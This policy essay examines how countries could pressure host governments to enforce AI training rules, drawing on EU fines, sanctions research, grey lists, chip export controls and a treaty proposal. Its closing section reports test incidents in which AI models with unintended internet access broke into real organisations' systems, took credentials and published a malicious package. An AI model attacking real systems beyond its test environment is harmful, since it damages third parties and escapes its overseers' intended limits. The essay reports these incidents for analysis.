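| Poland's Turów coal mine, 2021–22 | €500,000 a day | €68.5 million | Kept mining, then settled with the Czech Republic |
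| Poland's discipline of judges, 2021–23 | €1 million a day, later €500,000 | About €556 million | Replaced the disciplinary body after eight months |
| Hungary's asylum rules, since 2024 | €200 million plus €1 million a day | About €1 billion by December 2026 | Left the main rules in place |

In July 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend a disciplinary chamber that the government could use against judges who criticised it. Poland refused, and a daily fine of €1 million began in November. *Poland must pay fine in rule of law dispute, EU court orders* (Courthouse News, 2025) reported that Poland gave in in 2022, after the EU had withheld billions in Covid recovery money. Poland's recovery plan was worth about €35 billion, equal to almost a century of fines at that rate. The fine may have helped, but the recovery money was a much stronger reason to change the law.

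The change was also incomplete. In April 2023 the Court accepted that the new law did much of what its order required, and halved the daily fine, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The 2019 reform of the Polish judicial system* (2025). Poland never paid voluntarily, so the Commission deducted the money from other payments to Poland.

Polskie Radio's *EU court upholds fines against Poland over judicial reform* (2025) put Poland's fines at €556 million, or about €15 per inhabitant. The politicians responsible were not charged for any of it and lost nothing directly. To make a political point, Adam Szłapka, a minister in the next government, calculated that each of the 233 lawmakers who had voted for the chamber was responsible for about €2 million, according to Polskie Radio.

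By the time the General Court ruled on the deductions in 2025, voters had replaced the government that caused the dispute. Fortune's *$332 million down the drain* (2025) reported that Poland would not get its money back. A leader who expects to leave office before a penalty arrives can leave it to a successor. If country H's ministers care only about the half of the $1 billion that would fall due before the next election, enforcement saves them $50 million on average instead of $100 million.

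Ministers may notice the gains from hosting more easily than the losses from a penalty. A tariff might cost each of thousands of exporters a little, while the income from a data centre goes to a state electricity company, a sovereign wealth fund or a landowner with ties to the cabinet. The $200 million in the invented case could therefore influence ministers more than an equal loss spread across the country.

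### When leaders prefer to defy the order

Hungary's asylum case tested the effect of a much larger penalty than the Commission had requested. In December 2020, the Court of Justice found that Hungary was unlawfully preventing people from applying for asylum and removing migrants without proper safeguards. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Asylum policy* (2024) reports that when the Court ruled again in June 2024, Hungary had closed the transit zones where it detained applicants but had not fixed the other violations.

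The Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million at once and €1 million for each further day. According to the legal note *Case C-123/22 Comm'n v. Hung. (CJEU)*, the lump sum was more than 191 times what the Commission had sought, and the daily penalty more than 61 times. Hungary did not start paying, and Viktor Orbán, then prime minister, called the ruling "outrageous and unacceptable" (Associated Press, 2024).

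A fine of €365 million a year costs each Hungarian about €38. Orbán had built much of his political appeal on keeping migrants out, so giving in could have lost him more support than the fine did. The sociologist Johan Galtung argued in 1967 that sanctions on Rhodesia had similarly helped to unite its white population behind the government. An AI data centre is less emotive than a border fence, but a leader could present it as the country's route to technological independence, and a foreign penalty as an attempt to block it.

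Hungary's loss grew to €930 million by June 2026, according to Népszava's *Több mint 300 milliárd forintba került eddig az Orbán-kormány riogatása a menekültekkel* (2026). Péter Magyar had replaced Orbán after elections in April, but the fine continued because it binds the country rather than a particular government, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Migration* (2026). Magyar promised to keep border controls strict while looking for a way to end the fine.

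Magyar's proposal shows how a government might satisfy a court without changing much. Two temporary Hungarian rules expire at the end of 2026, including one that requires asylum seekers to register at an embassy abroad before they can apply in Hungary. In September Magyar suggested letting the restrictions lapse for as little as one day, then replacing them with equally strict rules that work slightly differently and comply with EU law, according to Portfolio's *Egyetlen húzással inthet búcsút a magyar kormány a milliárdos uniós büntetésnek* (2026).

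Experts doubted this would satisfy the Court (Euronews, *Expiring migration laws could be key to unlocking Hungary's EU fines*, 2026). By early December a lawmaker from Magyar's party thought a deal was close, but the Commission still insisted on full compliance with the rulings (Euronews, *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines*, 2026).

In the disputes over judges and asylum, the government itself was breaking the rule and could have complied by changing its own laws. A host government would also have to change a company's behaviour, so the dispute over Turów, an open-cast mine near the Czech border, is a closer parallel.

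The Czech Republic complained that the mine threatened its environment, including its groundwater. Poland had extended the mining permit by six years without an environmental impact assessment, which the Court's legal adviser considered a breach of EU law. In May 2021 the Court ordered Poland to halt mining while it heard the case, and in September it fined Poland €500,000 a day, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice dismisses Poland’s appeal* (2026).

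After the EU fined Poland over the Turow coal mine, the prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, said, "We are not going to turn off Turow" (DW, *Poland PM defiant after EU imposes fine over coal mine*). The mine and its power station produced about 7% of Poland's electricity, according to Notes from Poland (2026). If the station ran continuously at its capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, it would sell about €2.9 million of electricity a day at an assumed €80 per megawatt-hour, nearly six times the daily fine.

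Mining had not stopped when Poland and the Czech Republic settled in February 2022. Poland agreed to pay €45 million in compensation and complete an underground barrier to protect Czech groundwater. The dispute therefore produced some protection, but through negotiation rather than compliance with the order, and it is hard to judge how much the fine contributed. The mine and power station still supplied 5 to 7% of Poland's electricity in early 2026, according to Brussels Signal's *EU’s top court rejects Poland’s appeal against €68.5m fine over coal mine* (2026).

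Poland should have found this order easier to enforce than most, because the state-owned energy group PGE ran the mine (Enerdata, *Poland refuses to shut down PGE's Turów lignite mine*). The government could instruct PGE's managers, and nobody could move the coal to another country. Country H would be dealing with a foreign developer that could leave. But H might find the order less painful than Poland did, because it could close a data centre that trains models for foreigners without cutting off its citizens' electricity.

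### How often sanctions work

EU fines are an unusual kind of pressure. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, is the best-known source on the broader record of economic sanctions. Its 1990 edition examined 115 cases since 1914 and counted 40 successes, about a third. The 2007 edition covered 204 cases and found almost the same rate, 34%.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape rechecked the 40 successes and accepted only five, about 4% of all 115 cases. He attributed 18 of the others to military force, found that the target had never conceded in eight, classed six as ordinary trade disputes, and considered the evidence in three too unclear to decide.

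The two counts differ mainly because Hufbauer and his colleagues defined success differently from Pape. They scored each case from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning country achieved its aim, and from 1 to 4 for how much sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and called a result of 9 or more a success. Sanctions could therefore count as a success even when military force also contributed, as with the blockade of Germany in the First World War, when Germany was also losing on the battlefield. Pape counted a success only if the target gave in to a significant part of the demand and no other explanation for its decision was more convincing.

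Pape's standard is the better guide to what would happen if country A relied on a tariff alone. The higher figure is more useful if A would combine the tariff with diplomacy and other threats, as governments usually do. The success rate also depends on the size of the demand. In the 2007 edition, sanctions worked about half the time when they sought a modest change in policy. A government that has staked its economic plans on data centres may not see enforcing a rule on risk assessments as a modest change, though it sounds like one.

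Both counts probably understate how well threats work, because a government that gives in early never becomes a sanctions case. Daniel Drezner made this argument in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003). Such counts could easily miss a host that quietly tightened its rules after a warning from Washington.

The rates also measure only whether a government conceded, not whether a private company then changed its conduct. If a third of host governments give in and their enforcement works 40% of the time, as in the invented case, the sanction stops the breach about 13% of the time. At Pape's rate, that figure would be less than 2%.

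### From the government to the developer

A host government that has decided to act may struggle to investigate. Billing records show the size of a computing job but not whether anyone assessed its risks, so the government's inspectors would need documents that the developer may keep at its headquarters. The government might have no staff able to judge those documents. It could also lack the legal power to demand them if it attracted data centres by promising light regulation.

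Collecting a fine may be just as hard. The developer rents its computing power, so the chips in country H belong to the provider. Seizing them would punish the provider and every other customer on the site. The developer may own little there beyond data and a half-trained model, and it can copy both to another country. If it owned the data centre, H could seize much more from it.

Closing a site can also be expensive for the host. Many countries have signed investment treaties that let foreign companies claim compensation when a government damages their business. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion to settle disputes over the early closure of nuclear power stations, including an international arbitration claim by Sweden's Vattenfall. Country H might win such a case if it had enforced an existing law fairly, but the risk of losing adds to the cost of enforcement.

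The developer can still move. If it gains $500 million by skipping the assessment and moving costs $60 million in fees and delay, it still comes out $440 million ahead. Country A could threaten each new host, but every country that gives in makes hosting more valuable for those that hold out, because they face less competition. Threatening one host therefore does little unless the other possible hosts have similar rules or lack the chips to do the work.

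### When a state is responsible for a company

Country A would also have to explain what H had done wrong. Under the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is not normally responsible for the conduct of private people or companies. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as binding customary law.

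As an exception, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the company exercises governmental powers, acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. The International Court of Justice has interpreted control strictly. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it found that financing, training and arming the Contra rebels did not make the United States responsible for all their abuses, because the United States had not been shown to have "effective control" over the operations in which they were committed. Granting a building permit and selling electricity to a data centre involve far less control than that. Even if country H owned the data centre, it would not automatically be responsible for the developer's failure to assess its model.

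A state can still be responsible for its own failure to prevent harm. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. It ordered Albania to pay about £844,000, a debt the two countries did not settle until the 1990s.

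This is a duty of due diligence, so a state can meet it by making reasonable efforts, even if they fail. What counts as reasonable depends on what the state knew, what it could do and how serious the danger was. Country H would have a good defence if the developer had lied to it and it had no practical way to find out. Its defence would be weaker if it had ignored a written warning from A about the run.

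Even a successful claim against a government may leave the company unpenalised. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Argentina sued Uruguay over a mill that a Finnish company had built on their shared river. The court held that international law requires an environmental impact assessment when an industrial project might cause significant harm across a border. It also found that Uruguay had failed to inform Argentina properly before authorising the project. But it ruled that this finding was a sufficient remedy, rejected Argentina's claims about pollution, and let the mill keep operating.

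For AI, no comparable body of law yet sets out a host's duties over training runs. If the duty to assess risks exists only in country A's law, H breaks no rule of its own by ignoring it. A may still refuse to sell chips to H, since states are generally free to choose their trading partners within their trade agreements, but it can't easily present the refusal as punishment for a breach. The EU, by contrast, could fine Hungary and Poland because both had agreed to the treaties and the court's authority.

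A 2026 conference abstract, *From Compute to Coercion*, suggests that a state could meet a duty of due diligence by imposing the kinds of customer checks and reporting duties already proposed for compute providers. The demands would depend on the danger and on how much control a provider has. The proposal concerns AI-enabled influence, cyber and surveillance operations against other states, but the same measures would give country H some way to notice an unassessed training run.

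A due diligence standard also changes H's calculation. In the original example, H pays the $1 billion penalty if the developer finishes its run, however hard H tried to stop it. Suppose country A instead imposes the same penalty only if H makes no reasonable effort to stop the run. Enforcing then removes H's whole expected penalty of $250 million, even if the developer finishes anyway. That is more than the $200 million in lost hosting, so H enforces.

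H would prefer to make as little effort as possible. A $20 million fine might look like enforcement to a distant court, just as one day without the old rules might look like compliance in Hungary. Country A would therefore need to specify the effort it expected, for example that H must require providers to report large runs and give a regulator the power to suspend them.

### Why the host still matters

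The best argument for penalising host governments is that nobody else may lawfully use force at the site. In the *Lotus* case (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that, in general, a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory without permission. Country A can fine a developer that has money in A, and it can stop the sale of new chips. But if the developer has no assets in A and the compute provider already has all the chips it needs, only the host government's officials can legally enter the building and cut off the power.

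Host governments could also help verify agreements between states. Baker and colleagues think the risks of frontier AI may require such agreements, and that a government may be unwilling to restrain its own developers unless it can trust that rivals are doing the same. They also argue that reliable checks on how exported chips are used could replace some bans on whole countries, which block harmless uses as well as military ones. A host government could allow such checks, which no fine on a developer can provide.

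H's cooperation is valuable because H has legal authority over the data centre, but its leaders may still not want to cooperate. The value of their help also depends on whether the developer can move the project to another country. Suppose H detects a quarter of unassessed runs and stops 40% of those, which gives the developer a 10% chance of losing the run. If no other country can host the project and it is worth $5 billion, the expected loss is $500 million, the same as the gain from skipping the assessment. If the developer can move the project for $60 million, the expected loss is $6 million.

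Even though H is important, a penalty may not be the best way to influence it. In the original example, enforcing the rule would cost H $200 million and save it $100 million in expected penalties. Country A could make up the $100 million difference by raising the threatened penalty by at least $1 billion, but H's exporters would pay for it if A carried out the threat. A could instead offer H slightly more than $100 million in aid or investment, on condition that H stopped unassessed runs.

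## When pressure on a host government works

Country H had little reason to enforce country A's rule, because enforcement would drive away the developer and the $200 million a year that hosting brings in. Pressure on H works better if H also loses customers by being lax. If A closes its market to every model trained in a country without adequate safety rules, developers that want to sell in A have to avoid H. H can then win them back only by tightening its law.

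Whether H tightens its law depends on how much of its hosting income comes from developers that sell in A. If the share is 80%, staying lax costs H $160 million a year, while becoming strict costs at most the $40 million that comes from other customers. If the share is 30%, staying lax costs $60 million and becoming strict could cost $140 million, so H leaves its law alone. The tipping point is half, and A can push more countries past it by persuading other large markets to join the ban.

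This also changes the developer's calculation, at no cost to H's exporters of food and clothing. If sales in A are worth $3 billion in profit and A has a 25% chance of discovering where the training took place, training in H costs the developer an average of $750 million in lost profit. That is more than the $500 million it gains by skipping the risk assessment.

A market ban needs little help from the host government's officials, but most other measures depend on it. Those measures work only if the host government controls something the developer can't easily replace, such as a grid connection or a site with enough chips. The host government also needs a quick way to get the measure lifted. If the government applying the pressure names an act it can check, such as passing a reporting law, and lifts the measure soon afterwards, the ministers who give in will still be in office to benefit.

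### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whether jurisdictions, rather than companies or individual projects, meet international oversight standards. States would give jurisdictions a reason to seek certification by banning imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified ones. They could also stop exporting specialised hardware to uncertified jurisdictions. Under both measures, an uncertified country would lose export markets for these goods and its supply of new chips.

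Trager and colleagues suggest that a country might have to adopt both kinds of trade restriction before it could get a certificate. This would stop a certified country from buying cheap AI services in H and reselling them to everyone else. Each new member would also make it more expensive to stay outside the scheme. But a scheme with only a few small members would put almost no pressure on H, so its effect depends heavily on which markets join first.

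The import ban would be hard to apply as broadly as the proposal describes. If engineers use a model trained in H to design a car's gearbox, a customs officer can't tell by looking at the car. A narrower ban on AI services from uncertified countries would be easier to enforce, but it would still let the car in. Either ban might face a challenge under world trade rules, which generally forbid discrimination between similar products by country of origin but allow exceptions, including for security.

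Aviation, one of the models for the proposal, shows how certification can put pressure on a government through its companies. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet international safety standards. The FAA had not found fault with Mexican airlines themselves, but they could no longer add new flights to the United States, only keep existing ones, while their American competitors could expand. Mexico changed its aviation law in 2023, and the FAA restored its rating that September, 28 months after the downgrade.

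That was hard on careful airlines, and a careful developer in country H would have the same complaint. But the developer would also have a strong reason to lobby H's government for better rules, which it wouldn't have if A had put a tariff on H's fruit instead.

### The effect of a public list

A list of lax countries can have some of the same effect without a trade ban. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses in their controls. Each listed country agrees to an action plan, and the task force sends a team to check the reforms before removing the country. While a country is listed, foreign banks and investors may carry out extra checks or take their business elsewhere.

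The best-known estimate of the cost comes from Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold's *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. It covers 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017 and finds that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Foreign direct investment, which would include a foreign company's new data centre, fell by an estimated 3% of GDP. If country H had a GDP of $400 billion, the average reduction in capital inflows would be about $30 billion a year, or 150 times its income from hosting.

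Kida and Paetzold had to separate the effect of the list from other things that make investors nervous. They used machine learning to choose which of many economic variables to control for, then compared inflows with and without a listing. This reduces the risk that researchers pick controls because they produce a striking result. It can't correct for things the data doesn't measure, such as a political crisis that weakens banking supervision and frightens investors at the same time.

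Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. In 2016, Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki examined international payment messages and found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad. They found no change in the number of payments sent and little sign of an effect on trade. The United Arab Emirates, which was on the list from March 2022 to February 2024, attracted a record of about $23 billion in foreign direct investment in 2022. Investors apparently found the country attractive enough to accept the extra checks. A country with cheap electricity and plenty of AI chips might be in a similar position.

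The IMF estimate measures what listing costs a country, not whether the country then complies. Julia Morse tested compliance more directly in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). She found that since 2010 the list had significantly increased the number of countries with laws against financing terrorism. The task force reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law, up from 36% a decade earlier, but that many were still not using those laws effectively.

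A grey list for AI would probably have the same weakness. Country H could pass a model law on risk assessments within a year and never open a case. An action plan would therefore need to count actions, such as training runs reported and inspections completed. Completing such a plan takes time. Pakistan spent more than four years on the grey list, until October 2022, while it worked through 34 items.

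### Inspecting the ship instead of the flag

The shipping industry has dealt with lax host governments for much longer. A shipowner can register a vessel in a country it may never visit, and some countries collect registration fees without supervising the ships closely. In 1982 fourteen European countries responded by agreeing to inspect foreign ships in their ports under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding. Inspectors can detain an unsafe ship until its owner repairs it, whichever country's flag it flies, so the owner can't get it released by registering it somewhere else.

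The port authorities also rank flags by how often inspectors have detained their ships over the previous three years. Ships with poorly ranked flags face more frequent inspections, and repeated detentions can lead to a ban from the region's ports. Delays cost shipowners money, so a lax flag becomes less attractive, and the country that sells it loses business whether or not its government agrees to cooperate.

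Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff studied 4,080 Swedish inspections from 1996 to 2001 and found that the number of faults on a ship fell by 63% at the next inspection. Some of that improvement might have happened anyway, since a ship that inspectors see at its worst is likely to look better next time. The finding is still stronger evidence about conduct than the grey-list studies, because it is based on inspections of the ships and not just on the law of the country where they were registered.

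The closest equivalent for AI is a check before a model enters a country's market. Country A could demand the risk assessment and run its own tests, no matter where the model was trained. This would work fairly well for a company that wants to sell to A's banks and hospitals. It would not cover a model the developer uses only internally, and it would come too late if the danger arose in training or testing, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

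### Country measures in the November 2026 rule

The American rule on remote access to chips imposes duties on suppliers and data centres, and also puts pressure on particular countries. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and the Commerce Department can add other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers these five more likely than most to let chips reach forbidden users.

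In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation explained the choice of countries. He said the four Asian countries have been major hubs for sending chips to China or renting them to Chinese developers, and cited a White House statement that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. He found Brazil harder to explain but pointed to its large computing capacity and its looser rules on disclosing who runs a business.

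According to The National Law Review (2026), before the bureau grants a licence it will consider how effective the host country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. A Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers could therefore be refused a licence partly because of its government's record. This gives local companies a reason to press for better enforcement, as Mexico's airlines had, but the criteria are much vaguer than a grey-list action plan.

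Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need the licence. Their suppliers must instead send the bureau monthly reports that identify the buyers and their parents, any further users, and the type and number of chips. This exclusion is defensible because the American government can investigate and penalise those companies at home, but it also gives them an advantage. Microsoft could equip a data centre in Malaysia while a Malaysian rival was still waiting for a licence.

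Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies, told CNA that he expected new projects to be delayed by months and lenders to wait until operators knew when their chips would arrive (*US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*). He thought firms that rent from American cloud companies would suffer less. If customers move to American-owned data centres in the same country, its government loses little tax or electricity income, so the pressure falls mostly on local owners.

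The rule treats the United Arab Emirates differently. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that chips going there need a licence unless the transaction involves only companies that the US government has approved in advance. This is close to conditional access, but the condition applies to the companies, not the country.

The harshest measures against countries are still only threats. The bureau says it will monitor countries that "tolerate evasion" and may restrict imports from them, require more chip licences or downgrade their status under American export law. It may also blacklist the foreign companies involved or temporarily ban exports to them. Import restrictions have all the problems of country A's tariff, whereas blacklisting affects the companies that broke the rules. The word "tolerate" suggests that a government could protect itself by making a serious effort,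 even if some chips still got through.

### How Malaysia and Singapore responded

Malaysia had more to lose than most. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reported an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. That would put Malaysia at the tipping point in the earlier example. But the American measure is stronger than a market ban in one respect, because Chinese customers come to Malaysia for American chips. If Malaysia stayed lax and the chips stopped coming, it would have much less to offer them.

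On 12 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and how many AI chips they import. The United States didn't release its rule until four days later, but Malaysia was already expecting new American controls. News of the Megaspeed scandal had broken the previous weekend, and YTL Power, whose data centre business is an Nvidia partner, had lost an eighth of its market value that week. The threat of controls may have prompted the announcement, though the scandal and the falling share price would have been enough to explain it.

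The disclosure requirement was also still a plan when the rule took effect. The government expected to bring its data centre bill to Parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Johari said operators would have to declare only chips covered by American export controls. The operator of a data centre full of Chinese-made chips could train a very large model without declaring any of them. Malaysia is offering what Washington asked for, which is less than general oversight of AI training.

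Malaysian ministers otherwise promised to cooperate. Johari told reporters on 18 November that the government would inform all 117 approved data centre projects once it had the official requirements, and that anyone who wanted American chips had to follow American rules (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*). A week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said, "We will comply." The government also pledged to tell data centres not to serve companies on the American blacklist (The Straits Times, *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*).

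Malaysia could not yet do much to check who was importing or using the chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Parliament on 1 December, in remarks published in The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He asked the United States for a list of buyers. Malaysia has no licence requirement for importing AI chips and had never required data centres to identify their users. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, pointed out that confidentiality agreements bind most operators, and that companies which rent out only the building may not know who is using the machines inside.

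Nvidia's sales records might give Malaysia a list of importers, but more pressure won't. The country applying the pressure can therefore hinder enforcement by failing to help. Singapore complained that American officials had given it little help with its own 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and several other companies.

Singapore promised less than Malaysia but was better prepared. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reported Prime Minister Lawrence Wong as saying that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but will help American officials with checks and act against businesses that use Singapore to evade those controls. Wong said his government already knows how data centres in Singapore use their chips. In 2025 Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but only 1% of the chips were in use there. Wong thought the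 country could manage some loss of transit trade and was more worried about access for its own companies.

These governments may have cooperated readily because the rule required fairly little of them. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that in the worst case the restrictions would reduce Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That is a modest loss, but data centres and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, so ministers had good reason to reassure investors. By early December the two governments had promised a lot, but it was too soon to know whether any Chinese developer had lost access to computing power as a result.

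### Enforcing a treaty against states

Under the November rule, countries could lose trade. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose going much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with current methods. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of such AI everywhere, potentially for decades.

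The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. At the per-chip speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the banned level, so a secret project would need many more chips than the limit allows.

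Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition start by offering countries reasons to join, including security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on AI chips and on the equipment and materials for making them. The coalition could then add economic sanctions and visa bans. If a country still pursued superintelligence, the coalition would disrupt the work, using measures that could range from a cyberattack on a data centre to an air strike.

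They want enforcement against every country because a partial halt would not last. They estimate that the United States could pause alone for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused but let others continue, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. Chip controls are the most promising part of their plan, since a country cut off from advanced chips can't easily buy them elsewhere.

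The proposal carries serious risks, many of which it acknowledges. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, and inspections could reveal secrets. The agreement could make some forms of authoritarian rule easier. A mistaken report about a data centre could lead to an attack on a country that had broken no rule, and an attack on a nuclear-armed state could start a war. The coalition would have trouble enforcing the treaty against its leaders, China and the United States. Sanctioning either would cost other countries more than sanctioning Malaysia would cost the two of them, so each country's compliance would depend mainly on the other's threat to resume development.

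How much of this risk is acceptable depends on the danger from AI itself. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the treaty. Someone who put the chance at one in 100,000 would find it very hard to justify an air strike. Scher and colleagues also accept that governments do not yet have the political will for the treaty, and that better training methods could make its limits less effective.

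### When the state is the developer

If a government runs the AI project itself, any penalty on the state falls directly and fully on the developer. The state is also legally responsible for what its own agencies do, and it can't threaten to move the project to a friendlier country.

Governments are hard to deter because the penalty may have to be very large. A company skips a risk assessment to save money, but a government may believe that its army or its survival depends on the project. If it values the project at $50 billion and faces a 25% chance of a penalty, the penalty has to exceed $200 billion to deter it. Violations are also harder to detect, because the government controls the data centre, the police and inspectors' visas, and no independent compute provider reports the training run. The certification scheme is of limited use here because Trager and colleagues designed it for civilian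 AI.

The closest evidence comes from efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) found that American sanctions since the late 1970s had failed to halt weapons programmes already under way, but that the threat of sanctions had deterred countries that depended heavily on the United States from starting one. A state that relies on American chips might similarly decide against a forbidden AI project before spending anything. Once it has spent billions and tied the project to national pride, the same threat is likely to have much less effect.

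Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement shows that sanctions relief can persuade a government to scale back a programme it has already started. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Other countries lifted many of their sanctions in January 2016, on the day international inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken this and the other required steps. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors had continued to report that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran began exceeding those limits the following year. A government that gives up an AI project would want some assurance that the next US administration will keep the agreement. Inspectors would also find it harder to confirm that an AI project had stopped, because a data centre can return to ordinary work within hours, while a centrifuge hall has few other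 uses.

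## Establishing fault and dividing the penalty

Inspectors who find an unassessed training run in country H still have to work out who is to blame. The developer may have lied to the compute provider, the provider may have ignored the signs, or a government may have ordered the run. Baker and colleagues suggest using reports from providers and host governments as evidence. Either should usually notice a violation on its own machines or territory before an international inspector does. A report from one of them suggests that the party it names is at fault, while a provider or government that stays silent may be complicit.

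A provider's silence is weak evidence of complicity, however. Suppose that in 100 unassessed runs the developer deceived the provider 60 times, the provider was careless 30 times, and it was complicit ten times. Deceived and careless providers report a tenth of their runs, and complicit providers report none. That leaves 91 unreported runs, ten of which involve complicity, so silence raises the probability of complicity from 10% to only 11%. Reports can mislead too, because a complicit provider that expects an inspection could report its customer the day before.

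### Four explanations for a breach

The type of violation is early evidence of who is at fault. Baker and colleagues distinguish false declarations from accurate declarations of work that breaks the rules. A false declaration implicates whoever wrote it, usually the customer. If the customer declared the run accurately and nobody objected, the party responsible for reading the declaration should have to explain why. Undeclared work in a known data centre is hard to hide from the operator that bills for the chips. A large hidden data centre needs land and electricity, so local officials may well know about it even if they didn't order it.

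| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived provider | Forged certificate or ownership papers, dated records of the provider's checks | Bills that plainly contradicted the customer's account |
| Careless provider | Unanswered questions, unopened alerts, nobody assigned to read the logs | Working checks that the customer took trouble to evade |
| Complicit provider | Messages about the breach, altered records, an unexplained payment | The same price and treatment as other customers |
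| State-backed developer | Official orders, public money tied to the run, officials who receive the model | A government that investigates and shares what it finds |

A careless provider and a complicit one can leave identical usage records, because they differ in what their staff knew. In the invented case, the provider would need to explain a $360 million bill for a $300 million contract. It would also need to explain a broken seal on a chip, since it controls physical access to the machines. But investigators will often need an employee to tell them who knew, and their chances of finding out depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal or convincing those accomplices are.

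State backing can accompany any of the other three explanations. For example, a government might order a training run and have the developer deceive the provider about it. State ownership or a permit would not by itself make the state responsible, though the state may have failed in its duty of due diligence.

A government can also refuse to let investigators inspect a site. In nuclear inspections, refusing to cooperate can itself count as a sign of a violation, and Baker and colleagues note that an AI agreement could make refusal a breach in its own right. Investigators would then not have to prove what happened at the site. When evidence is unclear, Baker and colleagues propose starting with a request for clarification, followed by a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the computing cluster, and finally a partial penalty. The partial penalty would deter a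 state from committing many ambiguous violations that add up to a serious one.

All of this depends on somebody keeping the records. Baker and colleagues suggest that, to protect confidential data, companies might store the prompts and training data used for verification for only a few days if no discrepancy appears. That would be too short to establish fault in cases like the Irregular incidents, some of which were discovered months later.

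### The Irregular tests

Irregular is a security company that builds simulated networks in which AI developers test how well their models can hack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional organisation's machines and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations.

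The most damaging incident involved a fictional company whose name matched a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

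Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributed the shared name to "human oversight" and admitted that the company had left internet access on unintentionally. It also pointed out that nobody had instructed the models to attack the real site, and that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The two companies' accounts suggest this division of responsibility:

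| Failure | Irregular's part | Anthropic's part |
|---|---|---|
| The target had a real company's name | Chose the name and missed the match | None apparent |
| The test machines could reach the internet | Built the environment | Could have checked the connection before testing |
| The model had no clear boundaries | Designed the scenario | Told the model it was offline and set no limits on where to search |
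| Nobody noticed for months | Monitored its logs poorly | Did not review the transcripts closely until July |
| The model attacked real systems | None apparent | Trained the model and ran it without the usual safeguards |

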